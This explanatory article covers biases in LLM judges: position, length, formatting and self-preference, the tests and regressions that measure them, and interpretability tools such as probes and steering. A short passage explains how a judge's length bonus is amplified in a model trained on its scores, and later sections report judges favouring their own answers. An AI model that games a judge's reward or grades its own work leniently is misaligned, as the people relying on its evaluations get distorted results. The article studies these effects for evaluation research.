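# Explaining the preferences and biases of LLM judges

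## LLM judges and what it means to explain a preference

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to read an answer, usually one written by another model, and either score it or choose between it and a rival. The method spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and conventional programs cannot grade open-ended writing, for example by deciding which of two travel posts about Hawaii is more engaging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the approach. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) cite hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

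LLM judges consistently favour certain kinds of answers, such as longer ones or ones like their own. Statistical tests can detect these preferences, but detecting a preference doesn't establish exactly what the judge responds to, whether the preference is a fault, or how the model produces it. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, observe that the reason for a given preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the assessor who holds it.

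### How a judge reaches a verdict

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains instructions (I), a question (Q) and two answers (R₁ and R₂), and the judge gives a verdict (y) that names the better answer or declares a tie. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). In single-answer scoring, the prompt contains only one answer and the verdict is a grade, so the formula becomes y = LLM(I, Q, R). A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write some reasoning and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In either format, the developer can add a reference solution for comparison, which helps most in subjects such as mathematics.

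Pairwise judging and single scoring have different weaknesses. Ten models answering one question make 45 pairs but only ten single scores, so the number of judgments grows much faster with pairwise judging as models are added. The order of the two answers can also sway the result. A cautious remedy is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped and count a win only when both runs agree. Single scores avoid both problems, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. The same score from two judges may therefore mean different things. The two formats can also reveal a preference to different degrees, because a preference too weak to change a whole-number score may still decide a close comparison.

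A reward model also evaluates answers. It gives each answer a single number, which is used to train another model. To compare two answers, it scores each separately, and the one with the higher score wins. According to *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a prompted judge receives its criteria in the prompt and can explain itself in words, whereas a reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually offers no explanation.

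The training data consist of pairs of answers in which a labeller has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, σ is about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The formula doesn't include the labeller's reasons for choosing an answer. If the chosen answers are longer on average, the model can lower the loss by scoring longer answers higher.

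### Where the verdicts go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of LLM judges. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the share of comparisons the tested model wins is its win rate. If the judge favours longer answers, developers who want a high win rate have a reason to release a wordier model, even if none of them thinks wordier answers are better.

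Judges also monitor running systems as part of guardrails and toxicity filters. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a single-answer judge that decides at each step whether a process may continue. A bias in such a judge makes it block acceptable outputs or let through unacceptable ones.

A judge's bias has the widest effect when the judge is used to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and a language model then learns to write answers that earn a high reward. A cheaper variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human comparisons with an LLM's. The judge can also supply the reward directly. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) examines one such method, "Rubrics as Rewards", in which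 a judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria and that score is the reward.

This last method can pass a judge's bias on to the model in training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. If the judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error, but it does not remove a bonus given only to long answers. Suppose four of eight equally good answers are long, and the judge adds one point to each long one. The long answers then score half a point above the average and the short ones half a point below it, so the update favours length. A mild bias in the judge can become a strong one in the model it grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) treats the pairing of a biased judge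 with an optimiser as a separate problem from the bias itself.

### Preference and bias

A preference here means a judge's regular tendency to favour answers with some property, whether or not that is justified. Reliably picking correct answers over incorrect ones is therefore also a preference. A bias is a preference for something that should not count, or one that departs from a stated standard. Anyone who alleges a bias therefore has to name the standard, and three are in common use.

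One standard for assessing a judge's preferences is human choice. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) point out that a judge's preference for long answers is weak evidence of bias by itself, since the longer answers may be better. They therefore ask whether the judge favours length more than people do. They argue that a judge meant to stand in for human labellers only needs to agree with them, even where people are wrong about what helps them. But people also disagree with one another, so *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people to the rate at which people agree among themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the deeper objection that on some matters people have no settled opinion and simply produce an answer when asked, so matching those answers has no value.

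When a question has a correct answer, that answer is a firmer standard for evaluating a judge than human votes. Ye and colleagues illustrate several biases with the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. A judge that picks the wrong answer because it comes with an invented book citation has clearly made an error. However, most of what judges grade has no correct answer to check against.

The remaining option is a rule about what should not affect the score. Under the rule in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased judge gives the same score, on average, before and after any change to an answer that preserves its factual content and logical structure. Applying this rule requires no human labels or answer key. It suits surface cues, which are properties such as position, formatting or stated authorship that can change without changing the content. Few would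 defend a judge that raises a score because "GPT-4:" appears before the answer, but whether length should count is more contestable. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what a judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long, and acknowledges that wanting this comparison is a simplifying assumption.

The same judge can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, without either result being wrong. If people favour long answers and the judge favours them to the same degree, the judge is unbiased by the human standard but biased under a rule that length should not count.

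### Four questions about one judge

Suppose a developer notices that a judge usually picks the longer of two answers. In one comparison a user has asked how long to boil an egg. The short answer gives nine minutes for a firm yolk. The long answer gives the same time, adds times for softer yolks, recommends cold water afterwards, sets everything out as a list and ends with a friendly wish. The judge picks the long one. Somebody who asks for an explanation could be asking any of four things:

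1. Which property does the judge favour?
2. Does changing that property alone change the verdict?
3. Which internal process produces the effect?
4. Is the preference justified for this task?

Length is only a first guess at the property behind the verdict. The long egg answer is also more informative, better laid out and warmer in tone. Each of these is a confound, a second property that varies with the measured one and may be the real cause of the verdict. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, treat length as a surface factor. They propose that judges respond to the amount of information, which tends to grow with length, and to qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Hou and colleagues instead enter length and unique content into one regression as separate variables to estimate a weight for each.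 Both approaches test only the properties an analyst has listed, so they can't identify the friendly wish as a cause if the analyst didn't think to include it.

Even a well-chosen candidate may only accompany the true cause, so tests should change one property and hold the rest fixed. To lengthen answers without adding information, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had a model reword the list, and placed the reworded copy before the original, so that five items became ten. Soumik (2026), in a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, pairs two tests. In one, the longer answer is an expanded version of the shorter one; in the other, the shorter answer is missing its ending. A judge that prefers length should favour the longer text in both tests, while one that prefers completeness should favour it only when the other answer is cut off. It is hard to change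 only one property, though. Padding an answer also makes it more tedious, so a judge that marks down the padded egg answer might still like length but dislike tedium more.

An edit that flips the verdict establishes a cause in the text but doesn't show how the judge works internally. The developer may want to know what happens between the judge reading the long answer and writing the verdict. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical test for this kind of understanding, which is whether knowledge of a network's mechanisms lets somebody predict the network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Asking the judge for its reasons is easier, but the reply is also model output, and whether it matches the process behind the verdict has to be investigated too.

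Whether the preference is justified depends on the task. A cook who wants one number loses time on the long egg answer, while a beginner may welcome all of it. The same preference can be a bias in a judge of summaries but reasonable in a judge of tutorials. Even a complete account of the mechanism behind a preference would not show whether it is justified. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, leave to future work what they call a normative analysis of which preferences suit a judge for which task.

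### Tools for looking at texts and inside judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the embeddings of the two egg answers would be much closer to each other than to that of a paragraph about car tyres. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical summary of how they differ, which an analyst can compare with the judge's choices over thousands of pairs. Because the embeddings don't come from the judge, this method can suggest which property the judge favours but cannot show how it reaches its verdict.

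Researchers use hidden states for that. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer adds its output to this list. Xu and colleagues record the hidden state at the last token of the judge's prompt, after which the model writes its score.

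A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. An analyst could collect hidden states from a judge as it reads a thousand answers, label each answer long or short, and fit the classifier on half of them. If the probe sorts the other half correctly, the hidden states carry information about length, but the judge may not use it.

Unlike a probe, which finds only what someone has labelled, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to represent each embedding or hidden state as a few active features out of many, and to reconstruct the original from them. This helps because a model represents more concepts in its hidden state than the state has numbers, so a single number often contributes to several unrelated concepts. An analyst names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If those texts all contain numbered steps, the label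 might be "gives instructions as a list". The label is a hypothesis, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that such features need causal checks as well as plausible descriptions.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, and a direction is a line through that space along which some property varies. Subtracting the judge's average hidden state over short answers from its average over long ones gives an arrow pointing from "short" to "long". Steering adds a multiple of this arrow to the hidden state while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where h is the hidden state, v is the arrow and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. If the same short egg answer scores 6 normally and 7 under steering, then moving the hidden state along that direction can change the score. Steering with an arbitrary arrow of the same size is a good comparison, because any large enough disturbance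 may change a score.

Ablation removes the activity of one component, for example by setting its output to zero. Suppose the component is an attention head, a part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the judge stops favouring the long egg answer when the head is ablated, and otherwise grades as before, the preference depended on that head. Patching is less disruptive because it replaces the head's activity instead of removing it. The analyst runs the judge on the long answer, stores the head's activity, and inserts it in the same place while running the judge on the short answer. If the short answer now gets the long answer's score, the head carried the information behind the difference in scores.

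Repeating such tests over many components may isolate a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for a behaviour. In the egg example, one head might gather information about the text's length, a block in a later layer might turn that information into a representation of thoroughness, and a final head might pass that representation to the position where the judge writes its score.

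## Length, position and style: what statistical tests show and leave open

Researchers can study a judge's preferences without looking inside it. Most of this work uses one of three designs: swapping the order of two answers, altering one cue while holding the content fixed, or collecting verdicts on thousands of ordinary pairs and regressing them on measured properties of the answers. Researchers most often test length, order and formatting. Google still warned about all three in October 2026, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

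### Swapping the order of the answers

When a tester runs a comparison in both orders, a judge that responds only to content picks the same answer both times, while one that chooses by position switches answers.

Two numbers summarise the results over many pairs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the winner changes when the answers swap places. Position bias, as Norman and colleagues define it, is |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|, counted over both orders. Suppose the winner changes in 20 of 100 pairs. If the judge picks the first answer both times in ten of them and the second answer both times in the other ten, the flip rate is 20% but the position bias is zero. If it picks the second answer both times in all 20, the first answer wins 80 of the 200 verdicts and the position bias is 0.1. An indecisive judge can therefore have a high flip rate without favouring either position.

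Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal a bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, 0.192, yet its verdicts were among the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

With enough pairs, the tester can skip the second run and simply randomise the order. If order has no effect, the second answer should win about half the time. Wedgwood and colleagues did this with 27,734 pairs. Human annotators chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, but all three judges chose it more often:

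| Judge | Second answer chosen | p-value | Verdicts that order decides (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 3 × 10⁻²⁵⁰ | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 52.1% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |

If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, the last column can be calculated from the first. The second answer wins half the time in pairs decided by content, because the order is random, and always or never in pairs decided by order. Its overall share of wins is therefore 0.5 + (s − f)/2, where s is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the second answer in both orders, and f is the share in which it picks the first in both orders. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, s − f is 22.4 percentage points.

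The p-value is the probability of a lean at least as large as the one observed if order made no difference. It depends on the number of pairs as well as the lean, so it doesn't reliably show how large the lean is. GPT-5.1 leans by only 3.1 points, but a lean that large would almost never occur by chance over so many pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, or 59%. That lean is nearly three times as large as GPT-5.1's, but its p-value is 0.46, so it could easily be due to chance.

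A judge's preference can be statistically significant and large but still hard to interpret. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions with an objectively correct answer and recorded a winner for every pair. The 61.2% figure could therefore mean that order breaks ties between answers of similar quality, which does little harm, or that it outweighs real differences in quality.

The measured position bias also depends on the choice of test pairs. Soumik gave five judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie. Their net preference for either position was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which Soumik calls negligible. But a tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers. Soumik also had the judges compare 400 real MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, so about a sixth of its verdicts depended on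 the order or on random variation between runs.

### Altering one cue

To test a cue such as a citation, a tester adds it to one answer and tries to leave everything else alone. Ye and colleagues automated this in 2024 with a framework named CALM. The judge first compares two answers and gives a verdict y. Another model then edits an answer or the judge's instructions, for example by inventing a book reference or padding the text, while trying to preserve the answer's correctness and meaning. The judge compares the pair again and gives a second verdict ŷ. The robustness rate is the share of the N pairs on which the verdict stays the same:

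RR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts on pair i match and 0 if they don't.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the answers are unedited, so CALM also measures a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge repeats an unchanged comparison. Only the gap between this rate and the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit can be attributed to the edit. ChatGPT repeated 90.6% of its verdicts on unchanged pairs but only 56.6% after an order swap, which is a large effect. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when the answers carried the names of well-known models and 85.6% when nothing had changed, so the roughly one in seven verdicts that changed with the names added don't show a bias.

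The robustness rate treats all changes alike, so it falls even when an edit turns a wrong verdict into a right one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count only verdicts that start out correct. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, begins with pairs in which people have marked the better answer. For cues such as confident wording or attractive formatting, a model removes the cue from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. The bias sensitivity rate is then

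BSR = (verdicts correct before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts correct before the edit)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the edit makes 20 of those verdicts wrong, the rate is 25%. Counting only the pairs the judge got right before the edit separates bias from lack of knowledge. For example, a pair is excluded if the judge had already accepted 7 as the square root of 36.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges on 12 cues. Overall bias sensitivity rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model trained specifically for judging. Rates also varied between cues for the same judge. For example, o4-mini reversed 30.5% of its correct verdicts in the length test but only 5.6% in the test with added citations. Accuracy on unedited pairs was a poor predictor of bias sensitivity. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B had accuracies of 83.0% and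 83.1%, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

The edits should push verdicts towards the worse answer. For GPT-3.5-Turbo they mostly did, with 1,087 verdicts going from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, so much of its sensitivity rate may have little to do with a preference for the added cues. Random variation can't fully explain the changes from wrong to right, because reward models produce them too, and a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Either some judges penalise some of the cues, or the edits changed something else. The selection of pairs may also contribute, because Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer, which probably favours pairs that other strong judges get right.

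JudgeBiasBench's position test would also miss a bias towards the second answer, which Wedgwood and colleagues found in all three of their judges. The test puts the better answer first, then moves it to second place, and counts the verdicts that go from right to wrong. This catches a judge that favours the first answer, but one that favours the second tends to get the original comparison wrong, which removes the pair from the count. Any verdict it got right at first will usually stay right after the swap.

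Soumik avoids the need for a better and a worse answer by building pairs for which the right verdict is a tie. The bias score is

b = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

The style test compares two answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The target is the Markdown answer, which uses simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. If a judge picks the Markdown answer in 80% of pairs, the prose answer in 10%, and declares a tie in the rest, b is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Each pair appears in both orders so that a preference for one position isn't mistaken for a preference for formatting.

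Soumik tested length with the expanded and cut-off answers described earlier. A model wrote the expansions without adding new facts, and the cut-off answers kept about 40% of the original text.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
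| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Formatting had a much larger effect than position on four of the five judges, although position has received far more research. The length results differed in sign between judges. Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded padding as well as completeness, whereas Claude and GPT-4o rewarded only completeness. However, Claude's length result of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers short answers. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five judges at the frontier.

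Soumik also compared ways of reducing bias. On MT-Bench, the most effective method had the judge reason step by step, score the answers on five criteria, and compare them in both orders, with a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Agreement with human verdicts rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. It barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

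Claude's gain, at least, did not come from reducing the biases in the table. Under the same procedure, its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its length bias went from −0.12 to +0.14. GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced Claude's style bias to 0.49. The full procedure also lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. Soumik attributes such losses to the tie rule discarding correct verdicts.

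### Regressing verdicts on measured properties

Regression works with ordinary answers that nobody has edited. The analyst measures how the two answers in each pair differ and fits a formula that predicts the winner:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β₁ × Δlength + β₂ × Δcompleteness)

Here Δ is the first answer's value minus the second's, and σ is the logistic function. The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of extra length when both answers are equally complete, and β₂ estimates the effect of extra completeness when both are equally long. The constant α measures any tendency to favour the first position when the answers are equally long and equally complete. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers answers containing advertising, fits an order term of this kind for eight judges and finds that most favour the second answer.

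A second property can explain an apparent preference for longer answers. In an invented example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers and picks the longer one in 620. An analyst then labels each pair by whether the longer answer is also more complete.

| Hypothetical pairs | Number | Longer answer wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more complete | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Both answers are equally complete | 400 | 200 | 50% |
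| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

When both answers are equally complete, the 62% preference for length disappears and the longer answer wins exactly half the time. A regression on the same table would give completeness a coefficient of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and length a coefficient of zero.

This conclusion depends on the labels. Suppose the analyst misses the extra completeness in 100 of the 600 pairs, and the longer answer wins 70 of those. The "equally complete" group now has 500 pairs, of which the longer answer wins 270, or 54%, so the judge again appears to prefer longer answers. The opposite mistake, labeling padded answers "more complete" because they look thorough, can hide a real length bias, because the effect of length then shows up in the regression as an effect of completeness.

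Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found something similar in real data in *Play Favorites*, a study mainly of self-preference. Nine LLM judges and trained human raters scored 5,364 answers. The LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link "effectively disappears" when the regression includes the human scores. These judges apparently favoured longer answers about as much as people did, which leaves open whether people were right to favour them.

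An analyst can also test directly whether LLM judges and humans differ in how they treat length. *Skewed Score* (2025) fits a separate length coefficient for each grader, human or LLM, and checks whether adding these terms improves the statistical model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) subtracts the human score from the judge's score and regresses the difference on length. In its simulated data, length correlates with the human scores at 0.38 and with the judge's scores at 0.56. For each standard deviation of extra length, the judge's score rises 0.23 points more than the human score. Correlating length with the judge's scores alone would not have separated this excess from the association with length that human scores also show.

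### Why a detected preference can remain ambiguous

Two sound tests can give very different results for the same judge. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict on MT-Bench and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest cases of length bias in Soumik's experiment, had correlations of 0.001 and 0.003. But the MT-Bench answers differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik's pairs differ mainly in padding. A judge that favors padding could still show a correlation near zero if the longer benchmark answers were often worse in other ways, or if length helped on some questions and hurt on others. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length.

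It is hard to edit a response so that only one property changes. In 16 of Soumik's 50 length pairs, the model's "expanded" version came out shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score the verdicts by actual length. Zhou and colleagues describe a pair in which a user writes "I want to argue with you". The rewrite was meant only to make the worse reply look more attractive, but it turned the reply into a useful guide to debating, and their filter discarded it. Two human annotators checked 100 of the benchmark pairs that passed the filter and found that the originally better reply was still better in 97. For the formatting edits, this was true in 14 of 16.

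Even an edit that changes only formatting may change how useful an answer is. Headings and numbered steps can make a calculation easier to follow but add little to a poem. Soumik's style results fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred Markdown in mathematics (1.00) but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). The judges may be responding partly to readability, in which case Claude's score of 0.68 combines a reasonable preference for readable answers with an unjustified preference for Markdown itself.

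A human baseline helps to separate the two, but few tests have a good one. Soumik and one volunteer each judged 30 of the style pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, which supports the claim that they are biased by the human standard. GPT-4o chose it in 53%, close to the human figure. However, the two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so a larger group might give a different baseline. CALM has no human baseline because Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost and subjectivity of human raters. GPT-4-Turbo kept only 65.3% of its verdicts after edits to the emotional tone of an answer, but without a baseline it is unclear how many people would also have changed their minds.

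Position effects vary with the task and sometimes reverse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and found 329 comparisons in which order affected its verdicts. GPT-4o-mini picked the second summary in both orders in 273 of these, and the first in both orders in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary even more heavily, by 794 comparisons to one, although Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for it on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4 had one of the larger position biases in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.083, but was the only judge in *LLMAdBench* with no clear order effect in either condition.

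Question difficulty also matters. When Norman and colleagues moved from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers, Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell. A bias score therefore describes a judge on a particular task with a particular prompt, and developers can't assume it carries over to other tasks or prompts.

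The mix of pairs in a test can hide a preference. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies judges that compare answers about images and often favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When it was the wrong choice in half the pairs, their accuracy fell to slightly above random guessing.

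These tests also cover only cues that somebody already suspected. Soumik examined four: position, length, style and a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. CALM and JudgeBiasBench each cover twelve. A cue missing from the list could still explain a result. In the invented example, the more complete answers might have won because they also tended to address the question in their first sentence, rather than because they were more complete, and the table would look the same. Wedgwood and colleagues criticise this reliance on fixed lists and search for preferences automatically instead.

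## Self-preference: separating favouritism from better answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote. It is harder to test than a preference for length or formatting, because a tester can pad an answer or remove its headings but can't change who wrote it. The tester has to compare the judge's answers with other models' answers, which differ in quality as well as authorship. A strong model that rates its own answers highest may be biased, or its answers may be the best.

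### Subtracting an independent score

One way to separate favouritism from quality is to estimate how often the judge's own answers are better. Suppose each of two judges compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and a panel of unrelated graders compares the same pairs.

| Hypothetical judge | Judge picks its own answer | Panel picks the judge's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
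| A | 70 | 68 | +2 |
| B | 55 | 40 | +15 |

Judge B looks more biased than Judge A once the panel's figures are subtracted, even though A picks its own answers more often. The panel almost agrees with A, whereas B gives itself 15 wins that the panel would not give it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, apply this correction with "gold judgments", the majority choice of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is the logistic function. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the average gap:

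DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on 500 examples each from AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a German-to-English translation set. They gave each judge every pair in both orders.

Correcting for answer quality can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. Without the correction, these rates suggest mild self-preference by Qwen. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of pairs, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points.

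Some judges still had high scores after the correction. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, had a DBG score of 25.6 points in one comparison, against 0.2 for the instruction-trained version. Larger models had lower scores. When Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B, the score fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5B model to 2.1 for the 14B model.

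The gold judgments are only a proxy for quality. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models and preferred the larger model's answer in 63%, close to the gold judges' 66%. But the annotators and gold judges agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, so the gold judges' average preference is more reliable than their label for any single pair.

### Allowing for uncertain judges

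A judge can get a high DBG score without favouring its own answers. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win only 8% of comparisons, its score would be 42 points, about the same as Qwen2.5 0.5B's.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer, and measure the probability that the judge picks its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and measure the probability that the judge picks the replacement. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference, because the second comparison is about as hard as the first but doesn't include an answer from the judge.

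They applied this control to 16 models and nine datasets, reproducing the experiments of four earlier papers. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The AlpacaEval results, which reuse Chen and colleagues' data, show how much the control matters:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over picking another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
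| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges seemed the most biased because they were close to guessing. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favoured the judge's own answers.

Part of this rise could still reflect answer quality. The judge's own answer and its replacement both lose to the reference, but a strong judge's answer might lose narrowly while the replacement loses badly. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements from models of similar overall accuracy, which makes this quality gap less likely to explain the whole pattern.

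### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, approach the problem by comparing answers of equal quality. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The bias is

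β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of these pairs in which the model picks its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from equal pairs written by two other models. It is the share in which the judge picks a designated answer both times. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, β was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the strongest self-preference in the study. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so Claude tended to pick the other model's answer.

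Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias either way. The quality of a model's answers had no clear correlation with its bias. Models that judged accurately could still be biased. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and only three fell in between.

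Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style or length, but it probably removes only part of their effect. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so ρ₀ is roughly half the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whichever style the judge likes. A judge that likes bullet points and writes a lot of them could therefore have a positive β even if it gives its own work no special treatment.

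The three studies' results differ on how self-preference relates to capability. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference falls with model size, Roytburg and colleagues found that it rises with size in several of their results, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relation to capability. Roytburg and colleagues' control explains much of the fall that Chen and colleagues found. A developer can't assume that a stronger judge will be fairer to other models.

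Changing the judging procedure may reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four of the more biased models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced β by 31.5% on average.

### Possible causes

A judge might score a text higher because it recognises the text as its own. It might instead reward familiar wording, which its own answers contain more of. Or its training might have shaped both its answers and its standards, so that the answers tend to meet the standards. A commenter on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version of this last explanation. A judge in effect checks an answer by answering the question again, as a person marking their own exam would, and two attempts by the same model are more likely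 to match than attempts by different models.

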